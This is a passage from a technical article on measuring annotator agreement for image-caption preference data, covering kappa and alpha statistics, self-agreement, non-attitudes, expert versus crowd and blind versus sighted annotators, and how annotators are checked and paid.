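| CIDEr | 65.1 | 53.7 | 98.1 | 98.1 |
| CLIPScore | 56.5 | 60.3 | 99.3 | 99.4 |
| RefCLIPScore | 64.5 | 57.9 | 99.6 | 99.5 |

The question made almost no difference when one caption was wrong, but it changed which rules predicted the winner when both were correct. Length went from nearly useless to the best predictor of the four rules, while CIDEr fell close to chance.

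This fits the model, because a new question changes the average weights, m. If one caption is better on nearly everything, most choices of m give the same winner, but if each caption is better on some things, a modest change in m can reverse the result. In the market example, raising the average weight on appearance from 1 to 1.3 lowers p from 0.60 to 0.48, so B becomes the favorite, while p for the pair with a clear advantage stays at 0.92.

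The votes do not show why longer captions did better. They may have contained more information, or annotators may have used length as a shortcut.

### Large and small gaps in quality

Minni, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Modeling Image-Caption Rating from Comparative Judgments*, report human agreement directly, but on a very small scale, with eight people answering ten questions in each of several tasks. The captions came from a dataset in which other annotators had rated, from 1 to 5, how well each caption matched its image.

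In one task, participants saw two images, each with a caption, and chose the caption that fitted its image better. The two captions' earlier ratings differed by 2.57 points on average, and two participants agreed 95% of the time on average. In another task, both captions described the same image. Their earlier ratings differed by 1.16 points on average, and agreement was 90%. In both tasks, the majority always chose the caption with the higher earlier rating.

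Minni and colleagues plausibly attribute the lower agreement to the smaller gaps, but the difference between 95% and 90% is two votes. In the first task, 2 of the 80 votes went against the majority, and in the second, 4 did. The four dissenting votes on same-image pairs were also not concentrated on pairs with smaller gaps. Pairs with a dissenter had an average gap of 1.19 points, against 1.15 for the unanimous pairs, and one person chose a caption rated 2.50 over one rated 4.75.

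Percentages alone also explain little about why participants dissented. One participant cast both dissenting votes in the two-image task, while four people cast one each in the same-image task. The participant who dissented twice may have had an unusual preference or been careless, but two votes are too few to tell.

The ratings are also limited because they reduce each caption to a single number for how well it fits the image. A small gap between two ratings could mean that the captions are nearly the same or that their different strengths cancel out. High agreement on pairs with a small gap does not show that people would agree about captions A and B, which both fit the market photograph well.

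The same participants also rated individual captions from 1 to 5. When Minni and colleagues converted these ratings into comparisons, average agreement was 85%, lower than in either comparison task. The conversion left out captions that a participant rated equally, so the three percentages do not cover equivalent sets of choices.

### When a close vote is informative

Pairs on which annotators disagree can be worth keeping, because a close vote can be more informative than a lopsided one when the captions differ slightly on a quality that nearly everyone values. If 99% of annotators would choose caption A, another vote for A adds little information about the size of the gap in quality, since the share of votes would be nearly the same if the gap were somewhat larger or smaller. Near an even split, a small change in the gap changes the share more.

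Fisher information measures how much an observation helps to estimate an unknown quantity. In the model, one vote on a pair with p = 0.60 carries about twice as much Fisher information about the gap, measured relative to the noise, as one vote on a pair with p = 0.92, and about eight times as much as one vote on a pair with p = 0.99.

When annotators are closely split, each vote gives little information about which caption most of them prefer. For the pair with p = 0.60, a single vote picks the majority's favorite only 60% of the time, and it takes about 65 votes for their majority to pick it 95% of the time. For the pair with p = 0.92, the majority of three votes picks it 98% of the time.

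The 65 votes can come from different pairs. If many pairs differ mainly in whether a caption gives the right number of objects, a model can learn the value of correct counts from one vote on each pair, provided the error is not too large and does not consistently favor one side. Yu and colleagues had annotators correct the faulty parts of a response, which made such differences easier to isolate because the rest of the two versions stayed the same.

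Close votes are much less useful if annotators have no preference at all. *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences* (2026) describes a range of responses, from stable preferences, to weak ones that depend on how the question is asked, to answers with no preference behind them. An annotator who must choose between two captions that seem equally good may pick the one on the left or the longer one. Collecting more votes would then measure that habit more precisely.

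The market captions involve a trade-off, so repeated votes on them show how a particular pool of annotators weighs activity against appearance, which is useful if the pool resembles the intended readers. The votes do not show a small, shared preference for A. Jas and Parikh treat variation between people's descriptions of an image as a useful signal rather than noise, because modeling it can improve applications such as text-based image search. Developers could treat divided votes similarly, but only if the dataset preserves enough information to distinguish a slight preference that annotators share from a lasting division among them.

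## Measuring agreement between annotators

Developers can observe how often annotators give a caption pair the same label, but not the pair's choice probability. Most datasets condense this agreement into one statistic, although the same votes can look reliable on one statistic and close to random on another.

### Percent agreement and Cohen's kappa

Percent agreement is the share of items to which two annotators give the same label. It includes matches that happen by chance. For example, two people who choose between two captions by tossing coins agree half the time on average.

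Cohen's kappa corrects for this. James (2026), in *Counting on Consensus*, a guide to agreement statistics for language data, gives the formula:

κ = (Pₒ - Pₑ)/(1 - Pₑ)

Pₒ is the observed agreement. Pₑ is the agreement expected by chance if each annotator kept their own mix of labels but assigned them without regard to the item. Kappa is 1 for perfect agreement, 0 for agreement at chance level and negative for agreement below it.

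Suppose two annotators compare 100 caption pairs, where caption A comes from a new model and caption B from an old one. The table gives two made-up sets of results.

| | Balanced labels | Skewed labels |
|---|---|---|
| Both chose A | 45 | 76 |
| Only the first annotator chose A | 15 | 15 |
| Only the second annotator chose A | 5 | 5 |
| Both chose B | 35 | 4 |
| Percent agreement | 80% | 80% |
| Agreement expected by chance | 50% | 75% |
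| Kappa | 0.60 | 0.19 |

With balanced labels, the first annotator chose A on 60 pairs and the second on 50. By chance, they would both choose A on 0.6 × 0.5 = 30% of pairs and both choose B on 0.4 × 0.5 = 20%, so Pₑ is 0.50 and kappa is (0.80 - 0.50)/(1 - 0.50) = 0.60.

When the labels are skewed, both annotators usually prefer the new model, so they would often agree even if they ignored the captions. Chance agreement rises to 0.91 × 0.81 + 0.09 × 0.19, or about 0.75, and kappa drops to 0.19, even though the number of pairs they disagree on is still 20.

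Kappa can be zero or negative even when annotators agree on most items. For *PairPref* (2026), a benchmark on when a chatbot should use what it remembers about a user, two annotators checked 200 pairs of test items. One accepted all 200 and the other accepted 199. They agreed on 99.5% of the pairs, but kappa was 0 because their acceptance rates would produce the same agreement by chance. *From Judgments to Issues* (2026), on extracting legal reasoning from court judgments, reports a kappa of -0.11 for ratings that were identical 78.6% of the time and never differed by more than one point.

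A low kappa in such cases doesn't prove that the annotators judged badly. But high raw agreement on a common label is weak evidence of agreement on the rare one. In the skewed example, at least one annotator chose B on 24 pairs, but both chose it on only 4.

For caption pairs, the skew also depends on how the developer names the labels. If the interface shuffles the captions and the developer records whether the annotator chose the left or the right one, each label occurs about half the time and chance agreement falls to 50%. Kappa in the skewed example then rises from 0.19 to about 0.60, although no annotator has changed a vote. With these labels, kappa is twice the percent agreement, minus 1, so it is about 0.04 for pairs like the two market captions, on which annotators agree 52% of the time.

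### More annotators and other scales

Fleiss' kappa handles any number of annotators, provided that every item has the same number of labels. For each item, it uses the share of annotator pairs who agree:

Pᵢ = Σ nⱼ(nⱼ - 1)/(N(N - 1))

Here N is the number of annotators and nⱼ is the number who chose label j. If four out of five annotators choose caption A, Pᵢ is (4 × 3 + 1 × 0)/(5 × 4) = 0.6. The average of Pᵢ over all items replaces Pₒ, and chance agreement is calculated from each label's overall share.

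Krippendorff's alpha starts from disagreement instead:

α = 1 - Dₒ/Dₑ

Krippendorff's alpha is 1 − Dₒ/Dₑ, where Dₒ is the observed disagreement and Dₑ is the disagreement expected by chance. It can be computed even when some labels are missing. It also suits ratings, because its distance function can give less weight to a disagreement between 4 and 5 than to one between 1 and 5.

Researchers often describe ranges of these coefficients as "moderate" or "substantial" agreement. James notes that these thresholds are not universal and cites a review of 591 language datasets, which found that many reported kappa-type figures without accounting for imbalanced labels or sample size.

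*GroundCap* (Oliveira, Teodoro and Martins de Matos, 2025) used alpha to measure agreement on ratings of movie frame captions. The captions contain tags that link phrases to objects in the image. Some captions came from an automatic pipeline, some were pipeline captions that people had corrected, and some came from a model fine-tuned on both. Three annotators rated each caption from 1 to 5 on five criteria.

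| Criterion | Alpha, automatic captions | Alpha, human-corrected captions | Alpha, fine-tuned model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct links to objects | 0.62 | 0.48 | 0.84 |
| Coverage of detected objects | 0.51 | 0.47 | 0.80 |
| Accuracy of the description | 0.62 | 0.64 | 0.86 |
| Language quality | 0.03 | 0.35 | 0.60 |
| Overall quality | 0.54 | 0.41 | 0.82 |

Oliveira and colleagues conclude that language quality was the most subjective criterion, but its alpha of 0.03 may only reflect how little the captions differed in language quality. The automatic captions averaged 4.85 out of 5 for language, so most ratings must have been at or near the top of the scale. When captions differ so little, a few stray 4s can bring alpha close to zero.

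Alpha depends on how much the captions differ from one another as well as on how closely annotators agree about each one. A high average rating therefore does not always mean a low alpha. The fine-tuned model's captions averaged 4.91 for language with an alpha of 0.60, which can happen if a few captions are clearly faulty and annotators agree on which ones.

### The same agreement from different votes

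Even a plain agreement percentage can come from very different sets of votes. CapArena, a dataset of caption comparisons, has an agreement of 0.782. As the previous section showed, two annotators agree on a pair with probability 1 - 2p(1 - p). This equals 0.782 if every pair has a choice probability of about 0.88, with most annotators favoring one caption and a few dissenting. Average agreement is also about 0.78 if annotators are unanimous on 56% of pairs and split evenly on the other 44%, since 0.56 + 0.44/2 = 0.78.

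The first pattern could come from occasional carelessness, while the second suggests captions that are equally good or appeal to different people.

A third vote on each pair would not distinguish these cases, because all three annotators would agree on 67% of pairs in both. A fourth vote would distinguish them, because votes would split two against two on about 7% of pairs if every pair had a p of 0.88, but on about 16% if the dataset mixed unanimous pairs with coin flips.

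These calculations ignore ties. If annotators can call two captions equally good, agreement also depends on how often they use that option.

### The ceiling on measured accuracy

Developers usually test a reward model on votes it has not seen and report how often it scores the annotator's choice higher. Even a perfect model cannot reach 100% on this test when annotators disagree, because it gives the same answer for every annotator. Its best strategy is to pick the caption that most of the pool prefers. This matches a new vote with probability p or 1 - p, whichever is larger, so the model's expected accuracy on pairs like the market captions is at most 60%.

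The ceiling for a dataset is the average over its pairs, and two-way agreement alone does not determine it. At an agreement of 0.782, the ceiling is 88% if every pair has the same p, but only 78% if annotators are unanimous on some pairs and evenly split on the rest. Other patterns of votes give ceilings between these two values.

*TripScore* (2025), a study of travel plans, estimates annotators' accuracy from their agreement by assuming that a typical annotator is equally likely to be right on every item. With three possible answers, an agreement of 0.717 gives an estimated accuracy of 0.839. This estimate is too high if some items are clear and others are toss-ups.

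A model can still do better than an individual annotator. On the market captions, one annotator predicts another's vote 52% of the time, while a perfect model would do so 60% of the time. The gap is wider in identifying the pool's favorite. A single annotator picks it 60% of the time, while a model trained on many votes could pick it every time, because individual tastes and lapses partly cancel out. James cites advice against treating agreement between annotators as a hard limit on machine performance.

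*NegT2IBench* (Elfatairy, Bravo and colleagues, 2026) measures agreement on a related task, judging whether generated images match their prompts. Three annotators labeled each of 600 images. The best vision-language model had a kappa of 0.743 with the majority of the three, compared with 0.656 for one annotator against the other two. Elfatairy and colleagues note that the majority of three is a less noisy reference, which favors the model. On a finer measure, the share of the prompt's requirements that each image met, annotators had a higher rank correlation (0.711) than any automatic evaluator (at most 0.651).

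Human baselines also need checking. *TASTE* (2026), a dataset of designers' preferences between AI-generated graphic designs, gives one annotator's expected accuracy against a panel of five as 0.741 and suggests that a model can beat this by choosing more firmly where individual annotators waver. But the formula divides the winner's votes by five, so each annotator is compared with a panel result that includes their own vote. This raises the score enough that five people tossing coins would get 0.69.

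### Repeating the vote with new annotators

Average preferences can be stable even when individual votes are not. *LLMAdBench* (2026), a benchmark on advertising in chatbot responses, repeatedly split its votes into random halves and estimated average preferences from each half. Split-half reliability was 0.975 for ads with a label and 0.966 for ads without one. These figures measure the reliability of the averages and do not put an upper limit on agreement between individual annotators.

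In *Quality Estimation for Image Captions Based on Large-scale Human Evaluations*, Levinboim, Thapliyal and colleagues (2019) showed volunteers images with machine-written captions and asked whether each was a good caption for its image. Volunteers could answer yes or no, or skip the question. The paper defines a caption's quality as an average across annotators, P(GOOD), which is the probability that an annotator says yes. The researchers averaged each caption's ratings and rounded the result to the nearest eighth. The dataset, Caption-Quality, contains about 600,000 yes/no ratings, roughly ten per caption.

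For an image of a flower market, "flowers for sale at the market" scored 1.0 and "plants for sale at the local market" scored 0.625.

The scores also change with the group of annotators. Two captioning models wrote "people walking along the beach" for the same image, and different groups rated the two copies at 0.25 and 0.5.

To test stability more widely, Levinboim and colleagues had two different groups of ten raters score each of 509 captions, four weeks apart. The average difference between the two scores was 0.015, with a standard deviation of 0.212, and 85% of the differences were no larger than 0.25. The researchers concluded that the ratings were consistent and reproducible.

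The following calculation is not in their paper, but it shows how large the differences would be by chance. If a fraction p of the pool would call a caption good, the average of ten votes has a variance of p(1 - p)/10. The difference between two such averages has a standard deviation of

√(2p(1 - p)/10)

The difference predicted by chance is 0.224 when p is 0.5, 0.194 when p is 0.75 and 0.134 when p is 0.9. The observed 0.212 is in this range, so chance in which ten people voted could explain most or all of the differences, without any change in the pool's opinion. However, p varies by caption. If many of the 509 captions had a p near 0 or 1, chance would produce smaller differences than those observed, and something else would have to explain the rest. Rounding to eighths raises the prediction at p = 0.5 slightly, from 0.224 to about 0.244.

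The 85% figure is weaker evidence than it seems. If p were 0.5 for every caption, the scores would contain no information about quality, but about 79% of the rounded differences would still be no larger than 0.25. Differences between repeated scores show reliability only when compared with the differences between captions. Models trained on the scores learned to rank correct, helpful captions above others, which is better evidence that the scores contain a signal.

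### Self-agreement over time

Levinboim and colleagues used different people the second time, so their test does not show whether individuals would repeat their answers. Self-agreement over time is the share of repeated items to which an annotator gives the same label as before. For a choice between two captions, random answers would give 50% self-agreement.

In *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* (2026), participants compared chatbot responses to their own past questions. Ten of them returned three days later and repeated 75 comparisons without seeing their earlier answers. They chose the same response 51 times (68.0%). Agreement was 73.9% when they had originally rated one response "much better" and 58.6% when they had rated it "slightly better". The researchers therefore tested their reward model only on strong preferences.

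With 46 strong and 29 slight preferences, a gap of this size could be due to chance. Some changed answers may also have been moves to "about the same", which the scale allowed, rather than reversals. Still, 68% is low for a repeat after three days. Someone who picked their favorite 80% of the time on each occasion would give the same answer both times 68% of the time, since 0.8² + 0.2² = 0.68.

The gap between self-agreement and agreement between annotators measures how much annotators' tastes differ. If each annotator has their own probability of choosing caption A, the gap equals twice the variance of that probability across the pool. In the previous section's model of the market captions, the gap was 20 percentage points (72% self-agreement against 52% agreement between annotators).

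### When a label may not express a preference

Low self-agreement could also mean that the annotator had no preference to report. Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026) argue in *Measuring Human Preferences in RLHF is a Social Science Problem* (also titled *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences*) that developers should check for this before deciding how to combine votes. They draw on survey research from 1964, which found that many people gave almost unrelated answers when asked the same policy question at different times.

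Ghafouri and colleagues use "non-attitudes" for answers with no preference behind them and "constructed preferences" for judgments that people form on the spot. They add a category, "measurement artifacts", for problems with the task, such as a misread question.

Ghafouri and colleagues studied two datasets of ratings on text. In PRISM, people scored chatbot responses. In *PluriHarms* (Li, Mire and colleagues, 2026), 100 people rated the harmfulness of 150 prompts from 0 to 100. Ghafouri and colleagues looked for pairs of similar items that the same person had rated, and called the ratings inconsistent if they differed by at least 15 points. By this definition, 19.9% of 683 pairs in PRISM and 35.7% of 673 pairs in PluriHarms were inconsistent.

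Both percentages should be treated with caution. A robustness check on PRISM, with the same thresholds but 43,933 pairs, gives 54.9%, so the result depends heavily on which pairs the analysis includes. The PluriHarms figure covers seven pairs of prompts. In four of them, the researchers judged one prompt to be more harmful than the other, so a 15-point difference on those four pairs may be correct. The three pairs that differed only in wording are better evidence, and 16.7% of the ratings on them differed by more than 30 points.

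PRISM also provided 44 cases in which someone gave different scores to exactly the same response. One person scored a chatbot's friendly reply to "Hello" at 10, 50 and 100 on different occasions. Ghafouri and colleagues classified 25 of the 44 cases as non-attitudes, partly by judging whether anyone could plausibly have a preference about the content. They selected the cases for their inconsistent scores, so the cases do not show how common non-attitudes are overall.

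PluriHarms then tested how majority verdicts change without the less consistent annotators. It repeatedly sampled five annotators and took their majority verdict on whether a prompt was harmful, with 50 as the cutoff. The main text says that filtering changed the verdict on 18.6% of prompts. The appendix, however, reports changes on 17 of the 150 prompts (11%) when only the more consistent half of the annotators voted, and on another 11 when only the less consistent half voted. Together these are 18.7% of the prompts, which may explain the figure in the main text.

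This test measured inconsistency without the 15-point threshold, by comparing how much a person's ratings varied within a theme, such as child harm, with how much they varied across random groups of prompts. But PluriHarms deliberately includes both mild and severe prompts, so someone who paid more attention to severity than to theme could look inconsistent while having clear views. The less consistent half also rated harm 13 points lower on average, so excluding them removed a more lenient viewpoint along with any noise.

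The best reply to Ghafouri and colleagues is that an unstable answer can still reflect some preference. If errors do not favor one side, they average out over many votes, and models with separate terms for each annotator and item can account for some of the errors that do favor one side. PluriHarms offers some support. Li and colleagues gave GPT-4.1 one person's ratings of 100 prompts and asked it to predict that person's ratings of the other 50. The average error was 0.196 on a scale from 0 to 1, compared with 0.254 when the examples showed the group's average ratings instead. If the ratings were pure noise, a person's earlier answers would not help predict later ones. Part of the improvement may come from habits in using the scale, such as giving high scores to everything, which would not affect a choice between two captions.

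Ghafouri and colleagues respond that developers with a richer noise model would still not know what to do, since they should discard a label that reflects a non-attitude but improve the instructions if the annotator misread the question. They also acknowledge that repeating questions cannot identify labels that are reliable but invalid, such as those from an annotator who always takes "helpful" to mean "informative".

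Neither dataset contains captions, and both use ratings rather than choices. Someone could score a caption at 60 one day and 80 the next but prefer it to the same alternative both times. Developers of caption datasets can measure how consistently annotators choose by showing them some pairs twice. Ghafouri and colleagues suggest repeating 5% to 8% of each annotator's items, with at least 15 to 20 repeats per person. Twenty repeats are too few to judge most individuals, since someone whose true self-agreement is 68% could easily score anywhere from 48% to 88%. But 500 repeats across a dataset would be enough to estimate overall self-agreement to within about 4 percentage points, and would add $250 to a $5,000 budget in the researchers' example.

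## How annotator expertise and viewpoint change the labels

Developers often respond to noisy labels by hiring experts. An "expert" can be someone who is careful and practiced at the task, has strong language skills, knows the subject of the image, or is one of the caption's intended readers. These qualities affect different parts of the label variance.

Care, practice and language skill mainly reduce judgment error and have little effect on what an annotator wants from a caption. For example, an annotator who doesn't know the word "skylight" can't judge caption B properly.

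Subject knowledge also reduces errors, including some that don't show up as label variance. Suppose one caption of a chest X-ray correctly states whether there is fluid around the lung, and another gets this wrong but reads better. Annotators without medical training might nearly all choose the wrong caption, which would make the label reliable but invalid. Adding a few radiologists to the pool would then increase disagreement.

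Choosing annotators who resemble the intended readers changes the weights in the model of a vote. These annotators may favor a different caption on average, and they may agree with each other more or less often than other people do.

In the market example, removing all judgment error would raise agreement between two annotators from 52% to 53%. For the pair with a clear winner, rushed annotators would agree 52% of the time, and annotators taking ordinary care would agree 86% of the time. If expertise mainly reduces error, experts should usually agree when one caption is clearly better but still often disagree when each caption has its own strengths.

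### Careful annotators and clear answers

Hodosh, Young and Hockenmaier (2013) compared expert and crowd judgments of captions for Flickr8k, a dataset of 8,000 photographs with five captions each. Their systems matched photographs with captions from a pool of 1,000, so many of the captions had been written for other images.

The "experts" were 21 native speakers of American English, mostly local graduate students. Hodosh and colleagues put the word in quotation marks, but later descriptions, such as the one in *DISCODE* (2025), call them expert annotators. Three annotators scored each caption from 1 (unrelated to the image) to 4 (no errors). Krippendorff's alpha was 0.81.

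Crowdworkers saw a photograph with ten captions and ticked every caption that described it, allowing for minor errors. One photograph in six was a control with known answers, and the researchers used only workers who judged 70% of their control items correctly. Three workers judged each pair, for a total of 0.9 cents per pair.

Crowdworkers and experts agreed best, with a kappa of 0.79, when a caption counted as good for the crowd if at least two of the three workers ticked it, and for the experts if their average score was at least 3.33. Hodosh and colleagues chose these cutoffs after comparing several, so 0.79 slightly overstates the agreement. Still, the crowd accepted 98.6% of the captions that had a perfect expert score.

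A screened crowd could therefore come close to the experts' judgments, but both groups were mainly judging whether captions were correct. Even the best system's top captions averaged only 2.08 out of 4, and neither group had to choose between two good captions. The experts also had a finer scale and different instructions, which fill ten pages of the study's online appendix, so the comparison can't separate the effects of scale and instructions from those of skill.

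Choosing between good texts is harder, even with practice. In *A Pilot Study on Annotation Interfaces for Summary Comparisons* (Gooding, Werner and Cărbune, 2023), six trained annotators picked the best of five summaries of an article. They had at least six months of experience and earned a day rate, so they had no financial reason to rush. Their average kappa was 0.59. It fell to 0.46 when they moved to a new interface and had to rank several of the best summaries, then rose to 0.52 over the last 100 annotations. Practice probably helped, but the harder task may have caused part of the initial drop.

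Gooding and colleagues also cite an earlier summarization project in which researchers agreed on about 65% of the hardest comparisons and 80% of the easiest. Agreement reached 95% when annotators discussed the comparisons. Discussion can raise agreement by revealing an overlooked mistake or by leading someone to abandon a legitimate preference.

### Subject experts and crowdworkers

MultiPref, a dataset of chatbot responses, is a better test of how subject knowledge affects labels. It has 10,461 pairs of responses (*ResponseRank*, 2025). Its 227 annotators were ordinary crowdworkers and experts with a graduate degree in the relevant field, and two from each group labeled each pair.

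Subject knowledge does not settle these comparisons, since the two experts often disagreed. Jha (2026), in *Whose Gold?*, found that they gave different labels 50.1% of the time, counting a tie as a third label. Two annotators labeling at random in the same overall proportions would differ roughly 64% of the time, so the experts' kappa is only about 0.2.

Much of the disagreement in MultiPref seems to come from taste. *Diverging Preferences* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2024) sorted samples of these disagreements by apparent cause, allowing more than one cause per pair. How much detail to give played a part in 38% of cases, an unclear prompt in 20%, and errors in the responses in 14%.

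This is evidence, though not conclusive, that judgment error is the smaller problem. The researchers inferred the causes from the text without asking the annotators, and they agreed moderately with each other about those causes (a kappa of 0.59). An annotator who picks the longer response to save effort could also look like someone who wants more detail.

Jha also compared the experts with the crowdworkers on the 2,885 pairs where the members of each group agreed with one another. The two groups gave different labels on 23.6% of these pairs and chose opposite winners on 9.2%.

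Chance could explain much of this. Suppose all four annotators came from the same pool, nobody chose a tie, and each annotator had a 0.8 probability of choosing the more popular option in every pair. The two groups would then name opposite winners in 11% of the pairs where both were unanimous. To measure the real difference between the groups, researchers could shuffle the expert and crowd labels within each pair and see how often opposite winners occur by chance.

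Jha's test of three language models as judges is better evidence that the crowd and the experts differ. When a model gave the same verdict in both presentation orders, it matched the crowd's majority 3.7 to 6.9 percentage points more often than the experts' majority. Across all tested pairs, the gaps were only 2.2 to 4.3 points, and two of them were not statistically distinguishable from zero. Noisier labels from one group could also produce a gap, even if the two groups had the same taste.

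Labels from the two groups ranked the six chatbots in MultiPref identically, because many individual differences canceled out. The rankings may not match when more models are compared. Jha estimates that with ten models, switching groups would change at least one model's rank 86% of the time. Jha also suspects, but did not test, that differences between the groups affect reward models more than rankings, because reward models learn from individual labels.

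### Radiologists and the doctors who read their reports

A radiology report is a specialist's description of an image. In *Consensus, dissensus and synergy between clinicians and specialist foundation models*, Tanno, Barrett and colleagues (2023) asked 16 certified radiologists in India to compare pairs of chest X-ray reports, one from a radiologist and the other from a vision-language model. The annotators did not know which was which, and could choose the more useful report or call the two equivalent. Two annotators judged each case.

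For X-rays from a US hospital, the annotators considered the model's report equivalent to or better than the human report 43% of the time. At least one of the two annotators did so in over 60% of cases. If the 43% is an average over individual judgments, the two must have disagreed about whether the human report was better in at least a third of cases.

Some of the preferences probably reflected real differences in accuracy. When radiologists checked reports on abnormal US X-rays for errors, they found an average of 0.41 per report in the model's reports and 0.13 in the human ones. For abnormal X-rays from India, they found 0.12 in the model's reports and 0.15 in the human ones. Across all the Indian cases, annotators considered the model's reports equivalent or better 60% of the time. Annotators without medical training would probably have missed many of these errors.

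Subject knowledge can't make up for missing information. The original radiologists had the patient's history and earlier scans, while the annotators had only the current X-ray. The annotators could therefore mark a correct comparison with an earlier scan as an error.

Specialists also miss errors or disagree about what counts as one. In *Error Detection in Emergency Radiology Reports Using a Large Language Model*, 12 radiologists looked for errors in reports, and the kappa between pairs of radiologists ranged from 0.02 to 0.66.

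Doctors in different jobs can also want different things from a report. *Comparison of AI-generated radiology impressions* (Phadke, Suresh et al., 2026) covers impressions, the short conclusions of radiology reports, for 200 CT scans of cancer patients. Each scan had three impressions, written by a radiologist, a model customized for the hospital, and a general-purpose language model.

The radiologists who wrote the original impressions and another group of radiologists both clearly preferred the human and customized impressions to the general-purpose model's. Oncologists, who use the impressions to treat patients, had no significant preference. They rated the general-purpose model's impressions as slightly clearer, perhaps because these were longer, averaging 75 words, compared with 41 for the human ones and 34 for the customized ones.

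Members of the same group often disagreed too. The independent radiologists had an alpha of 0.67 on how concise an impression was, but only 0.03 on which impression they preferred. The oncologists had an alpha of 0.29 on preference. The radiologists could largely agree that an impression was long without agreeing that this made it worse. The low agreement on preference is consistent with differences between annotators, but the study did not have the same people repeat the comparisons, so inconsistent choices by individuals may also have contributed.

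Each of these groups had only three people, so the results can't establish what oncologists or radiologists want in general. Several of the researchers also work for Rad AI, which sells radiology software. Their affiliation is more of a concern for the customized model's high scores than for the disagreement among doctors.

### Blind and sighted readers

In *Accessible Visualization via Natural Language Descriptions* (2021), blind and sighted readers disagreed strongly about whether chart descriptions should include the writer's interpretation or outside context. Among blind readers, 63% (19 people) firmly opposed including such content. One wanted "straight facts, not presumptions or guesstimates." Among sighted readers, 41% (37 people) said the most useful descriptions told a story, stated an important conclusion or gave deeper insight. Only 4% explicitly wanted to exclude such content.

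A likely reason is that sighted readers can check an interpretation against the chart, while blind readers have to rely on the description. More careful sighted annotators might agree with one another about a description that tells a story, but their labels would still be a poor guide to what blind readers want.

The study used charts, so the percentages may not apply to photographs. Still, it suggests that sighted people asked to imagine they can't see an image, as Kapur and colleagues' participants were, may choose differently from people who rely on captions every day.

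Recruitment can exclude blind and low-vision readers. Kreiss and colleagues recruited blind and low-vision participants through email lists because the crowd platforms that supply large samples are inaccessible to blind workers. Developers who use only these platforms will probably get few or no labels from blind readers.

Blind annotators can't check a caption against the image themselves. *CANVAS* (2026) cites research showing that blind users place too much trust in captions that sound certain. Developers could ask sighted annotators to remove inaccurate captions first, then ask blind annotators to choose among the rest.

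### Experts as supervisors

Developers can also use experts to supervise a larger workforce. For *MM-RLHF* (Zhang, Yu and colleagues, 2025), over 50 annotators produced more than 120,000 comparison pairs for images and videos in two months. Eight multimodal research experts with strong English periodically checked the work and discussed it with the annotators. Low-quality samples went back for re-annotation. Their review can correct mistakes, but if they return labels just because they disagree with them, the dataset will increasingly reflect the eight experts' own preferences.

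The researchers used human annotators because they thought models weren't good enough at noticing fine visual details and subtle differences between responses. In their tests, GPT-4o was much worse than human experts at comparing responses. Models have improved greatly since then, so this argument needs to be tested again.

Part of what looks like an effect of expertise may come from having more time, which is another reason comparisons between experts and crowdworkers are hard to interpret. Annotators for *MM-RLHF* spent over 8 minutes on average on an image question that called for a long answer, while the Flickr8k experts spent about 12 seconds per caption. The *MM-RLHF* task was much larger, though, since it included scoring several responses and explaining the ranking.

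High agreement among CapArena's graduate students, or among the paid experts who labeled the reward-model test set Multimodal RewardBench, does not show that their expertise was responsible, because better pay or clearer instructions could also have raised it. To isolate the effect of expertise, researchers would need to give experts and crowdworkers the same captions, instructions, pay and time.

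### Checking and paying annotators

The usual way to monitor annotators is for an expert to relabel some of their pairs and see how often the labels match. This is difficult for preferences because a careful annotator can legitimately disagree with the expert. *How Humans Help LLMs* (Liu, Wang and colleagues, 2025) compares expert relabeling with self-consistency checks, in which annotators label some pairs twice.

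They assume that an annotator judges carefully with probability η and otherwise picks at random. If a careful annotator would choose caption A with probability p, and the expert with probability pₑ, then

P(annotator matches expert) = 1/2 + 2η(p - 1/2)(pₑ - 1/2)

For the market captions, p and pₑ are both 0.6 if the expert comes from the same pool. A careful annotator would match the expert 52% of the time and someone tossing a coin 50%, so agreement with the expert would hardly distinguish them. For the pair with a clear winner, a careful annotator would match the expert 86% of the time.

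Liu and colleagues estimated how many labels an expert would have to check in four text preference datasets. For three of them, even an ideal test would need about 100 to 500 labels per annotator to keep errors reasonably low. The fourth needed far fewer because most of its comparisons had a clear winner. If each annotator produces 1,000 labels a week, checking that many every week would be impractical, and a company would also need a way to check the experts.

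For self-consistency checks, the formula is

P(same answer twice) = 1/2 + η(1 - δ)/2

Here δ measures how inconsistent annotators are when they are being careful. It is 0 if they always repeat their answer and 1 if they repeat it only half the time. In the earlier model of the market captions, annotators repeated their answer 72% of the time, which is much easier to distinguish from coin tossing than 52%. By Liu and colleagues' formulas, an expert would have to check roughly 120 times as many labels at 52% as at 72% to estimate an annotator's care equally well.

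This advantage disappears when captions are nearly equal, because careful annotators repeat their answer on such pairs only about 52% of the time. Liu and colleagues expect δ to be small, but the 68% self-agreement in *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* would imply a δ of 0.64 even if every participant was fully careful. Self-consistency checks therefore work best on pairs where annotators have stable preferences, even if those preferences differ between annotators.

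Companies can also link pay to the results of either check. A binary contract pays a bonus when an annotator passes a threshold, while a linear contract raises pay steadily with the average result. Liu and colleagues compared the company's outcome under each contract with the ideal case, in which it could observe care perfectly. If n is the number of checked labels and I is the Fisher information in each, the company's loss shrinks in proportion to

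1/√(I n log n) for a binary contract

1/(I n) for a linear contract

In one mathematical model, annotators weigh their pay against their effort, and careless labels are random. Quadrupling the number of checks in this model reduces the loss to about a quarter under a linear contract, but only to a little under half under a binary one. No other type of contract in the model can reduce the loss at a faster rate than a linear one.

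Real annotators can be careless in a consistent way. Someone who always picks the longer caption would pass every self-consistency check, and a bonus for consistency would encourage this. An annotator who asks a chatbot to choose might also pass, although swapping the order of the captions could expose some who do this. The three models in Jha's test reversed their choice on 24% to 45% of pairs when the order changed.

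Control pairs can catch some of these habits, for example when the longer caption contains an obvious error. Developers can also estimate each annotator's reliability statistically and give some labels less weight, as *RE-PO* (Cao, Xu and colleagues, 2025) does. However, this may make an annotator with unusual preferences look unreliable.

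## Rating captions one at a time or comparing them

A developer can show an annotator one caption and ask for a score from 1 to 5, or show two captions and ask which is better. Most preference datasets use comparisons, partly because many researchers believe that people compare captions more consistently than they score them. Results from studies that tested this belief are mixed, and the studies that came closest to changing only the format found small differences.

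### What each format asks of an annotator

To rate a caption, an annotator needs a personal sense of what a 3 or a 4 means. Suppose one annotator gives market captions A and B a 5 and a 4, and a stricter one gives them a 3 and a 2. Their scores differ, but both prefer A by one point. If the dataset has only the strict annotator's 3 for A and the lenient annotator's 4 for B, caption B looks better.

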